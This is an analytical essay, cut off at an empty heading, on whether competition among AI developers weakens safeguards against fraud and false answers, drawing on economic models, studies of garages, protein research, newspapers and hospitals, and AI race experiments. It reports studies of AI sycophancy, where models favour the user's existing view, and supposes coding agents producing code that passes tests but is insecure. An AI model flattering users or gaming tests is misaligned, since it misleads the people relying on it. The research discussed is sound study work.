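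A developer can also argue that the criminal who used its model caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, suggests that developers may owe a duty of care to third parties, but could defend themselves by arguing that a user "jailbroke" the model, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The user's act would break the chain of causation between developer and victim. The developer might have to prove that its safeguards had been sufficient, so a defence that reduces its liability could also give it a reason to keep some protection. *How Should AI Liability Work*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that software has mostly escaped this kind of liability so far, although AI may end that.

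Even a developer that pays for harm may pass the cost on to its customers. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells access to its AI to other firms. Making the provider liable for accidents leaves safety investment and profits unchanged because the provider raises its fees. That result depends on the model's assumptions about prices, and a company whose rivals escaped the same liability would find it harder to charge more.

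Fines must be larger when some cases go undetected. At a = 0.1, the developer keeps the safeguard only if it expects to lose at least 5 more by dropping it. If regulators catch one case in four, the fine must be at least 20, which a small company may not be able to pay. A company with assets of 8 can't lose more than 8 however much harm it does, so a gain of 10 is always worth the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles raise this problem of limited liability in an early version of their work on AI regulation.

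The later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), shows that taxes on harm also fall short when developers disagree with the rest of society about the risks. A developer that bears 30% of the harm, but sincerely expects that harm to be 20 instead of 50, expects to lose only 6, so it goes ahead. The paper proposes that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the product.

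Developers protect their reputations mostly to keep customers, so reputational pressure does little for victims of fraud. A developer known for helping scammers might still lose corporate clients who don't want to be associated with it.

### Why the weakest safeguard matters most

In the 2013 race model, only the winning developer's precautions affect the risk of catastrophe. The risk of fraud depends on the precautions of every company, including those with few customers, because a thief turned away by nine companies can go to a tenth.

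Suppose n developers each have a safeguard whose strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The average strength is 0.5 however many developers there are. The chance that all n safeguards are stronger than x is (1 − x)ⁿ. Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives the expected strength of the weakest safeguard, 1/(n + 1), which is 0.33 for two developers and 0.09 for ten.

A crowded market could make misuse easier even if the race argument is wrong that competition makes developers less careful. With more developers, there are more chances for one of them to have bad safeguards, so the weakest safeguard gets weaker. The average safeguard can stay the same while this happens, so anyone who tracked only the average would miss it.

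Real safeguards aren't random, because developers copy one another's methods and face some of the same laws. If they all chose exactly the same strength, extra developers would make no difference. The tool with the weakest safeguard may also work too badly to be worth using, or thieves may not know about it. In the illustration, though, a legal minimum raises the weakest safeguard much more than the average. If a rule forced every developer below 0.3 up to that level, the expected strength of the weakest of ten safeguards would rise from 0.09 to 0.30, and the average only from 0.50 to 0.55.

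*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, that arises even if everyone means well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each acts if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain random errors, so the person who acts is the one with the highest estimate, who is likely to be too optimistic.

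If F(x) is the probability that a person's error is below x, and V is the true value of the action, the probability that at least one of N people takes it is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly act 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person acts rises to about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the group is biased or selfish. Similarly, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, but only one had to believe they could do little harm. Thomas Austin reportedly believed this when he released a dozen or two there in 1859.

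Publishing an open-weight model fits this description well, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can undo it. Commercial motives would make the problem worse, since a developer that stands to profit may release a model even if it expects the release to do more harm than good. But developers read the same research and may make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, a group of ten developers would be no more likely to release a harmful model than a single developer.

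Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back enough to cancel the bias. In their example, where the true value is uncertain, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. The group could also vote, or agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused some genetic experiments until they could discuss the dangers. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks have often been right, and that the principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. A company that followed the principle would also lose customers to one that ignored it.

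### "A rival would supply it anyway"

A developer can use the weakest-safeguard argument in its own defence. If the thief can get his letter from another company, a developer that refuses him loses a customer and protects nobody. The inequality should then use the extra harm this developer causes, which may be close to zero, instead of the total harm H.

This defence can be correct for a single developer, but only if a rival's tool is already available, about as good and as cheap, and easy for thieves to find. It is weaker if any of these conditions fails. Thieves using a worse model may write less convincing letters, and if they have to wait six months for a tool, banks have that time to prepare.

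A thief needs only one willing supplier, even if every other supplier refuses. The Pentagon Papers case was similar, although many people welcomed the outcome. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) reports that after a court stopped the *New York Times* from printing the papers, Ellsberg offered them to three television networks, which all refused. The *Washington Post* then agreed to publish them, so the networks' refusals did not keep them secret. The government's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that it would be "futile" to block material that had already come out.

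The defence fails when all the developers use it together. Suppose ten companies offer equally good tools, and harm of 50 occurs if at least one of them has a loose safeguard. If all ten are loose, each can truthfully say that tightening its own safeguard would prevent no harm. These individual effects add up to zero, but if all ten companies tightened their safeguards, they would prevent the whole 50. Any gain that each company hoped to make by taking customers from the others also disappears when all ten have loose safeguards.

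A developer also rarely knows what its rivals will do. If each of nine rivals has a 20% chance of being loose, there is a 13% chance that all of them are strict, in which case one company's restraint prevents all of the harm. On average, its restraint prevents 6.7 out of 50. With only one such rival, the average would be 40. The defence that rivals would cause the harm anyway is therefore stronger in a more crowded market, but it always depends partly on a forecast of what they will do.

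Forecasts about rivals can be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

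It can also be hard to keep every company strict. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat in which a government tries to pay newspapers to suppress a story. A newspaper that prints the story while all the others stay silent earns all the revenue from it, so the government must offer each newspaper at least that much. If suppression is worth 100 to the government and the story would earn 30, the government can afford to pay three newspapers but not four. The same reasoning would apply if ten developers all refused a profitable request, since the first to give in would have the whole market for it. This makes the claim that a rival would supply the tool more plausible, but it also supports rules that bind every developer.

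### When competition makes answers more accurate

Unlike fraud, false answers often hurt the developer's own customers, and economists have long argued that competition helps customers get what they want. Gentzkow and Shapiro model how this could work for news. In their model, some news companies always find the story if there is one, while others find it only if they spend money on reporting. A monopolist of the second kind has no reason to spend, because readers who see no story can't tell whether there was one. If it competes with a company of the first kind, readers can see which stories it missed, so it has to start paying for reporting. People can make the same comparison by asking two chatbots the same question.

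Competition might even make up for developers with bad motives. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each made to favour one drug company. The models' biases differ, and their objectives average out to match the doctor's. If a user's interests are close to some weighted mix of the developers' interests, competition can serve the user almost as well as a model perfectly aligned with the user would. But the proof doesn't cover people the user might harm, or assume that the user is honest, so under the same condition competition would also serve a thief well.

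These arguments assume that customers want the truth. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who also like to see their beliefs confirmed. A reader is less satisfied when the price is higher, when the news is more slanted, and when it is further from the reader's own belief. If readers dislike slant and disagreement equally, a newspaper does best by reporting something halfway between the facts and the readers' belief. The effect of adding a second newspaper depends on the readers.

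- If readers want only information, neither a monopolist nor two competitors slant the news, and competition just lowers the price.
- If readers all share one belief, two newspapers slant as much as one, and again only the price falls.
- If readers disagree, competition increases the slant. With beliefs spread evenly from −1 to 1, a monopolist slants towards 0, but two competitors slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which is further out than their most extreme readers.

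In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan compared the last case to two sellers on a beach. If both stand in the middle, they can compete only on price, so they move apart. A reader who buys both papers ends up well informed, because each prints the facts the other leaves out.

A newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, but a chatbot can adapt its answer to each user. Each conversation then resembles the market in which all readers share one belief. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model would imply that a second company lowers the price in that market without changing the slant. Someone who consulted two chatbots would get the same slant from both, and so lose the benefit of reading two newspapers with opposing slants.

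Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a pattern that fits this fairly well. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they already believe. They sent 102 models from 17 companies the same opening messages about 30 decisions, with one version for each way a user might be leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and the slant showed no significant trend after 2024. The study had no market without competition for comparison, so it can't show that competition has no effect.

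Customers don't seem to want ever more flattery. In an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, 1,500 participants rated an especially sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one. A slanted answer can also still contain enough information to correct a mistake. The ordinary chatbot favoured each person's side, yet talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together.

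In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested more directly whether people want truth or confirmation. They told American voters about a real newspaper article that reported either both main findings of an official study or only the one that suited one party, then offered them a newsletter from the same paper. Learning of a bias against their own side reduced sign-ups by 27% among Trump voters and 48% among Biden voters, while learning of a bias towards their own side made no significant difference in either group. The researchers estimate that accuracy and confirmation matter about equally, which puts these readers between the two theories.

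The effect of competition on bias also depends on why people prefer sources that agree with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that many people trust a like-minded source because they think it is more accurate. Competition can reduce that kind of bias, because a rival can expose the source's errors. It does much less if people knowingly choose slanted sources because they enjoy them.

Customers must also be able to check what they are told, and checking doesn't always push a company towards the truth. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the advertised ones. In this model, truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, however the user checks. If she checks every answer equally often, the company does best with answers that are bolder than the evidence warrants,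 because a better-informed AI would give bolder answers. If she mainly checks answers that surprise her, and does so often enough, some of the company's best answers lean towards what she already believed.

### What data could check

Each of these theories can be tested. The best tests would compare similar markets with different levels of competition, or one market before and after a new competitor enters, because most things about AI change from year to year regardless of competition.

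| Theory | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Developers ignore harm to outsiders | When a rival arrives, protection against fraud weakens more than accuracy does, and it weakens less where developers are liable |
| Misusers go to the loosest tool | Criminals gather on the least protected tools that are good enough, and move when one of them tightens its safeguards |
| A rival would supply it anyway | One company's stricter safeguards reduce misuse of its own product but hardly change total fraud, while a rule for all companies reduces the total |
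| Competition rewards accuracy | Errors fall faster after a rival arrives, especially on questions where users can easily check the answer |
| Users prefer confirmation | Answers to the same question shift with the user's stated opinion, and the arrival of a rival doesn't reduce the shift |

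## Evidence on competition and carelessness from other industries

The first link, from competition to carelessness, is easier to test outside AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they all face much the same competition, whereas New York State has thousands of garages, and the number of nearby rivals varies widely. Economists have compared more and less competitive settings in protein research, car inspections, newspapers and hospitals. More competition was associated with worse work in the first three, but with fewer deaths in hospitals.

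### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public archive of these structures, the Protein Data Bank, to test whether scientists rush the projects with the most rivals. They could measure a team's speed because the archive records when the team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure. The archive also includes quality measures for each structure, such as how well the proposed structure fits the data.

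Hill and Stein first predicted how often other papers would cite each protein structure, using only what scientists knew beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. The higher-ranked proteins were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams. Scientists finished their structures two and a half months sooner (a structure typically took 1.8 years), but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the drop from the median to the 25th percentile.

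The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for a protein's size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the gap by only 10%. Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better check. They publish papers on only a fifth of their structures, so they lose little if someone else finishes first. Their work was also worse on promising proteins, but by much less. Comparing their quality gap with that of other researchers suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviation gap.

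In the most direct comparison, though, structures that ended up in a recorded race were hardly worse than the rest. Hill and Stein's explanation is that recorded races are a noisy measure of competition, because scientists respond to the threat of a rival and most threatened projects never end up in a recorded race. That seems plausible, but it leaves only indirect evidence for a causal effect. For example, structures of human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical uses, were about 0.2 standard deviations worse. This is evidence about competition only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

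Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival team was very likely and others that it was very unlikely. Those expecting a rival planned to submit after 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Answers from about 8,000 researchers in other fields mostly followed the same pattern. These are stated intentions, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted in the wider survey replied. Still, rivalry had a much larger effect on the "release sooner" part of the first link than on the "take less care" part.

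Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap with improved versions, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and a team usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. As an informal remedy, researchers once left a protein to whichever team had first grown crystals of it, but that custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

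### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state sets. Owners want their cars to pass and are less likely to return to a garage that fails them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages did between 2007 and 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

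Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this amounts to about one in 80 of the cars that failed. The first rival probably had about three times this average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if garages had no nearby rivals.

A crowded district might have better-maintained cars, or mechanics who learn tricks from one another. Several comparisons point to competition instead.

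- Garages that serve only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours.
- A mechanic can cheat by wiping the fault codes from a car's computer, and the rules made this easier for cars built before the 2001 model year. Each rival raised the pass rate of those older cars by 0.25 points and had practically no effect on newer ones.
- Rivals made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.
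- Garages in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

The comparison between older and newer cars is the most convincing, because the same garages tested both. But Bennett and colleagues never saw anyone cheat, and they caution that the results don't definitively establish causation, because garages choose where to open. A study of car makers also found that fiercer competition went with more cheating on emissions, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

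### Newspapers with a new rival

A newspaper has to pay for its newsroom no matter how many copies it sells, so losing readers to a rival leaves less money for reporting. Cagé (2017) measured this effect in *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, using records of 287 French local dailies from 1944 to 2014. She compared counties where a newspaper entered with similar counties where none entered during the same years.

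A new newspaper took nearly a fifth of the existing papers' circulation and about 40% of their revenue. The existing papers ended up with 19% to 35% fewer journalists. The total number of journalists in the county did not rise, partly because some moved to the new paper, where they covered many of the same events. In data from 2005 to 2012, an additional newspaper was associated with a drop of 25% to 32% in the amount of hard news, such as coverage of public affairs, that each paper printed. Turnout in mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

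*Media competition, information provision and political participation* (Cagé, 2019) found that in recent decades the effect of competition between newspapers was stronger in counties where the population was more alike, and that there was little impact in mixed counties. When readers are similar, two papers compete for the same market instead of each finding its own. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson found a related pattern in the United States, where newspapers printed less news, and especially less original reporting, once they had to compete with television.

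None of this evidence measures misinformation. Cagé counted journalists and hard news, and a newspaper with fewer journalists and less hard news can still be accurate. Publishers also choose which counties to enter, so other differences between counties could explain some of the results, although the counties she compared had been on similar trends beforehand.

Studies of other countries found different effects on turnout. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) found that newspaper entry in Italian cities raised turnout and made municipal government more efficient. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2009) found that an additional American newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, the same amount that it fell in France. The American effect came mainly from the first newspaper in a market, so it is better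 evidence about the effect of having a newspaper at all than about competition. The Italian result is harder to reconcile with the French one.

### Hospitals that had to attract patients

English hospitals provide the best evidence that competition can make a service safer. Before 2006, local agencies of the National Health Service (NHS) bargained with hospitals over prices and numbers of patients, and doctors referred people to the facilities available. According to *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the government then required that every patient be offered a choice of five hospitals, and it paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. It also gave patients information on the quality and timeliness of care. Because prices were fixed, hospitals could no longer attract more patients, and the money that came with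 them, by charging less.

The reform applied to the whole country, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) instead compared changes at hospitals with several others nearby, which had to compete for patients after 2006, with changes at isolated hospitals, which hardly had to compete. For example, if deaths had fallen by three per thousand patients at hospitals with others nearby and by one per thousand at isolated hospitals, the study would have attributed a fall of two per thousand to competition.

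The data covered 162 hospitals, each of which discharged about 68,000 patients a year. Where competition was more feasible, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost the same. So the better results don't seem to have come from higher spending, and the hospitals don't seem to have saved money by discharging people too early.

This design is stronger than comparing crowded and isolated hospitals at one moment, because it allows for differences between them that don't change over time. It assumes that the two kinds of hospital would have changed in the same way without the reform. That could be wrong if, say, big-city hospitals were already improving faster for other reasons. The reform Gaynor and colleagues studied also introduced choice, public information and fixed prices together, so we can't assume that choice alone would have saved lives.

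In the 1990s, NHS hospitals competed for contracts from local purchasers who could bargain over price. Purchasers could see the hospitals' waiting times but not their death rates, which nobody published. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage reported in 2008 that competition in those years was associated with shorter waiting times and more deaths after heart attacks.

### What separates the cases

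Hospitals and garages both had fixed prices, so fixed prices can't explain why hospitals improved and garages got worse. When companies can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers care about, which was survival for patients and a certificate for motorists.

| Case | Does the customer want the corner cut? | Can the customer see quality? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
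| Protein structures | No, but journals reward the first team | Yes, if they check the scores | Later researchers and their funders |
| Emissions tests | Yes | Yes, as a pass or a fail | Everyone who breathes the air |
| French newspapers | Probably not | Partly, since missing stories are hard to notice | Readers and their towns |
| English hospitals after 2006 | No | Yes, from published information | Patients |

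Competition helped where customers disliked the shortcut, could detect it and would suffer from it themselves. All three conditions seem to matter. Motorists could see exactly what they were getting, but this made things worse because they wanted the wrong result. A public score helps only if people base their choices on it. Protein scientists could look up a structure's quality, but quality still fell because the main reward went to whoever finished first.

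With so few cases, other explanations could also fit the pattern. For example, hospitals employ doctors with strong professional standards, and garages may not have an equivalent. But the pattern is consistent with the theory that companies neglect harm to outsiders, and with the fact that competition affected older and newer cars differently in the same garages.

### Where AI products fall

Competition between chatbot developers should reduce the false answers that users can notice, because users don't want them. It may do little about the rest, much as competing hospitals in the 1990s improved waiting times but not death rates. Refusals are closer to the case of garages, because customers dislike being refused and the harm from leniency falls on other people.

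Video generators are probably the AI products most similar to the garages. Customers can judge realism in seconds, and many would prefer no visible label and few limits on showing real people. If someone uses the product to impersonate a company's finance director, the harm falls on the company and the director. This harm doesn't come from poor quality, since a more convincing video is as useful to a fraudster as to an honest film-maker.

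Competition could plausibly lead coding agents, which write and run software for their users, to produce code that passes more tests but is no more secure. Customers want code that works and can test whether it does, but a security hole may go unnoticed until a criminal finds it, and much of the harm then falls on people whose data the customer holds. The garage comparison applies again when someone asks an agent to break into a system, except that a company's own security staff may have good reasons to make the same request. A loose rule on such requests therefore has some public benefit, unlike a false emissions certificate.

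On this reading, it is more plausible that competition weakens safeguards against misuse than that it increases false answers that users can check. These comparisons are only analogies, so the size of the effect in garages is not a sound estimate of its size in AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The French result depends on a market that hardly grew. Total circulation rose only a little when a newspaper entered, so the new paper's readers came mostly from its rivals. AI companies have all been gaining customers, so a new competitor doesn't necessarily leave the others with less money for safety work. The comparison would fit better if the AI market stopped growing. AI companies can also compete on price, which the garages and hospitals could not do. Price competition might reduce the pressure to be lenient, or it might reduce the budget for testing.

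The garages' pass rates rose with each additional rival up to about the sixth. If AI followed the same curve, the biggest change would have come when a second serious developer appeared, and a sixth or seventh would add little. But garages compete for this year's customers, whereas some AI developers also believe they are competing for a single enormous prize. The protein races are a closer match in that respect, although their prize is a publication.

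AI developers can usually fix mistakes faster than structural biologists. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can tighten a safeguard within days, while researchers took years to replace a poor protein structure with a better one. An early release may therefore do less lasting damage than the protein study implies, unless the model is open-weight.

Enforcement also differs. A lenient garage was breaking the law, and in 2010 New York revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109. Few rules specify which requests a chatbot company must refuse, so it has less to fear from being lenient. But regulators and journalists can watch a few famous companies more closely than 11,000 garages.

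All four studies also measure the typical result, but misuse depends on the weakest safeguard available. In New York, competition mainly reduced the number of unusually strict garages. About 11% of garages without a nearby rival were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9% of garages with one. The difference at the lenient end was too small to be sure of. A motorist with a dirty car needs only one lenient garage, so losing a few strict ones may hardly affect him. A criminal likewise needs only one lenient chatbot, so competition could make the average AI company less careful without giving him anything he couldn't already get.

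## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

Researchers can write the rules of an experiment so that speed and safety conflict, which was not possible in the studies of garages, newspapers and hospitals because those examined existing markets. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Between June 2024 and July 2025, they recruited 471 people online to play companies competing for "technological supremacy". Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The players were 28 years old on average, and 44% were from South Africa.

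### How the game works

The computer pairs players at random, and neither learns who the other is. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half steps. Players also earn points each round, and 100 points are worth £2.

- If both choose Safe, each gets 1 point.
- If both choose Unsafe, each gets 2 points.
- If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

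A race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps then wins 100 points, or the two share the prize if they are tied. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tie also face this risk, but losers do not.

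Suppose Ana and Ben play under the 60% cap and the race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Points, Ana and Ben | Total steps, Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 and 2 | 2.5 and 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 5.5 and 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 and 1 | 6.5 and 6 |

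Ana wins by half a step. She has 8.4 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize, but she chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so her risk of a setback is 36% and her expected score is about 69 points. Ben keeps his 6.6 points. If he had chosen Unsafe in round four, they would have tied, and each would have had an expected score of about 37.

Half a step is worth so much because the prize is far larger than the points earned in the rounds. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins outright and can expect about 99 points even under the 90% cap. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. Under the 60% and 90% caps, both players would therefore do much better if both always chose Safe, but each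 has a strong reason to choose Unsafe slightly more often than the other.

### How people played

Domingos and Han preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected people's attitude to risk to influence how often they chose Unsafe. They measured this attitude beforehand by having each person pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

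The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time under the 60% cap and 56.4% under the 90% cap. Their choice of gamble didn't predict how they played.

The researchers added the group with the 10% cap after seeing the first results. These players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from the other two groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison. But they played months after the others, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant. People may well take fewer risks when the risk is larger, but the experiment is only weak evidence of this.

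The clearest other pattern in 2,888 choices by 338 people was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the coefficient in the fullest regressions was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the regression included the player's first choice. This means that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. A rival's Safe choice likewise made a Safe reply more likely, so players may have copied safe choices as well as unsafe ones.

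The finding in the study's title, about falling behind, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were a full step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant at the 5% level, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. It also depends on what the players had just done. In a simpler regression that treats all situations alike, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference could be chance. Part of the difficulty is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

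Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than preregistered ones because the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data. Someone who tests twenty patterns in pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level. The rival's effect (p = 0.002) would still be significant after a fairly strict correction for testing many patterns, but the effect of falling behind would not.

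The only regression that Domingos and Han planned in advance shows weaker effects in the same direction. It accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. A rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of the player choosing Unsafe by a factor of only 1.3, and neither this effect nor that of falling behind quite reached statistical significance. We also can't assume that the rival's choice caused the player's, because the rival may have been reacting to what the player did earlier. An experiment with a computer rival that chose at random would settle this. To test the effect of falling behind, researchers could vary where players start, as Kassab and Xie did in a laboratory race about research investment (*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 2025).

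### Everyone had a rival

All the players were in a race, with the same prize for outpacing the other company, so the experiment shows how people behave in a race but not how much less careful the race made them. Domingos and Han list this among the study's limits.

A rough calculation suggests how a comparison group without rivals might have played. Imagine someone playing nine rounds alone under the 60% cap, with a guaranteed prize of 50 points. She gets 1 point for each Safe round and 2 for each Unsafe round, as two players who choose alike do. Each Unsafe choice would gain her 1 point but lose her about 4 on average through the risk of a setback. If she cared only about money, she would always choose Safe, whereas people in the actual race chose Unsafe more than half the time. The race may not explain the whole difference, because people also take unprofitable risks out of curiosity,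 boredom or miscalculation. We would need a group playing alone to know how often.

The setback also hurt only the winning player, who had taken the risk, so *a* was 1 in the earlier inequality, B > aH. A developer whose chatbot writes the letter to the pensioner may bear almost none of the harm. Selfish players would presumably have been less careful if a setback had cost a stranger money, although some people take more care with other people's money than with their own.

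The rules also made Unsafe faster than Safe, so the experiment could not test whether precautions delay a company, which is one of the main uncertainties about the first link.

Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, not only on the risks that individual developers face. Their results give this advice limited support because competitive pressure was the same in every group. Players' tendency to copy a rival suggests that agreements between companies could help, if players treat a rival's restraint as a reason to show restraint themselves.

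### AI models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, compared people with seven AI models in the same game. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Most of these are small, cheap models, although the paper's title describes them as "frontier". Each model played against a copy of itself.

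In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time (not counting the first round). The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the Gemini models.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
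| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Each model tended to play much the same way every time, which is the largest difference between models and people and one the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its 33% average doesn't describe any race it played. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people used all eleven, while both Claude models used almost only two, both of which began with each side choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano's average was very close to that of people, but it responded differently to its rival. The rival's last choice was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's.

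The instructions affected the models' choices more than the race did. In some versions, the instructions described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the seven models tested this way, two of which were not in the main comparison. Among people, the most and least cautious groups in the gamble test differed by only about five points, which could have been chance.

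It isn't clear that the models understood the game. People had to pass a comprehension test before playing. The researchers tested the understanding of only one model in detail, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was small and already old. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a round would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. When the researchers changed the story used to present the same game, the model's share of Unsafe choices varied from 0% to about 33%. A stronger model would probably do better on the arithmetic, but that doesn't show whether the seven models in the main comparison understood the game.

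The study also included races between three, four or five companies. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies increased. GPT-5-nano chose it in 16% of its decisions with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 84%, 87% and 84%, respectively.

GPT-5.4-nano's 84% with three companies is well above its 54% with two, but the extra rival may not explain the difference. Pham and colleagues had no two-company races that matched the larger ones, and adding companies changed the points each could earn as well as the number of rivals. When everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a race of two and 0.33 in a race of three, and loses 0.2 in a race of five. The scoring therefore leaves a careful company worse off in a larger race even if all its rivals are careful too. There were also only ten races for each combination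 of model, cap and number of companies.

The larger races show why it is hard to measure the effect of falling behind. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead, which fits the idea that trailing companies take more risks. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. The researchers suspect this is because the companies that chose Unsafe most often had moved into the lead, not because being in the lead made them choose it more.

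### Comparing rivalry with no rivalry

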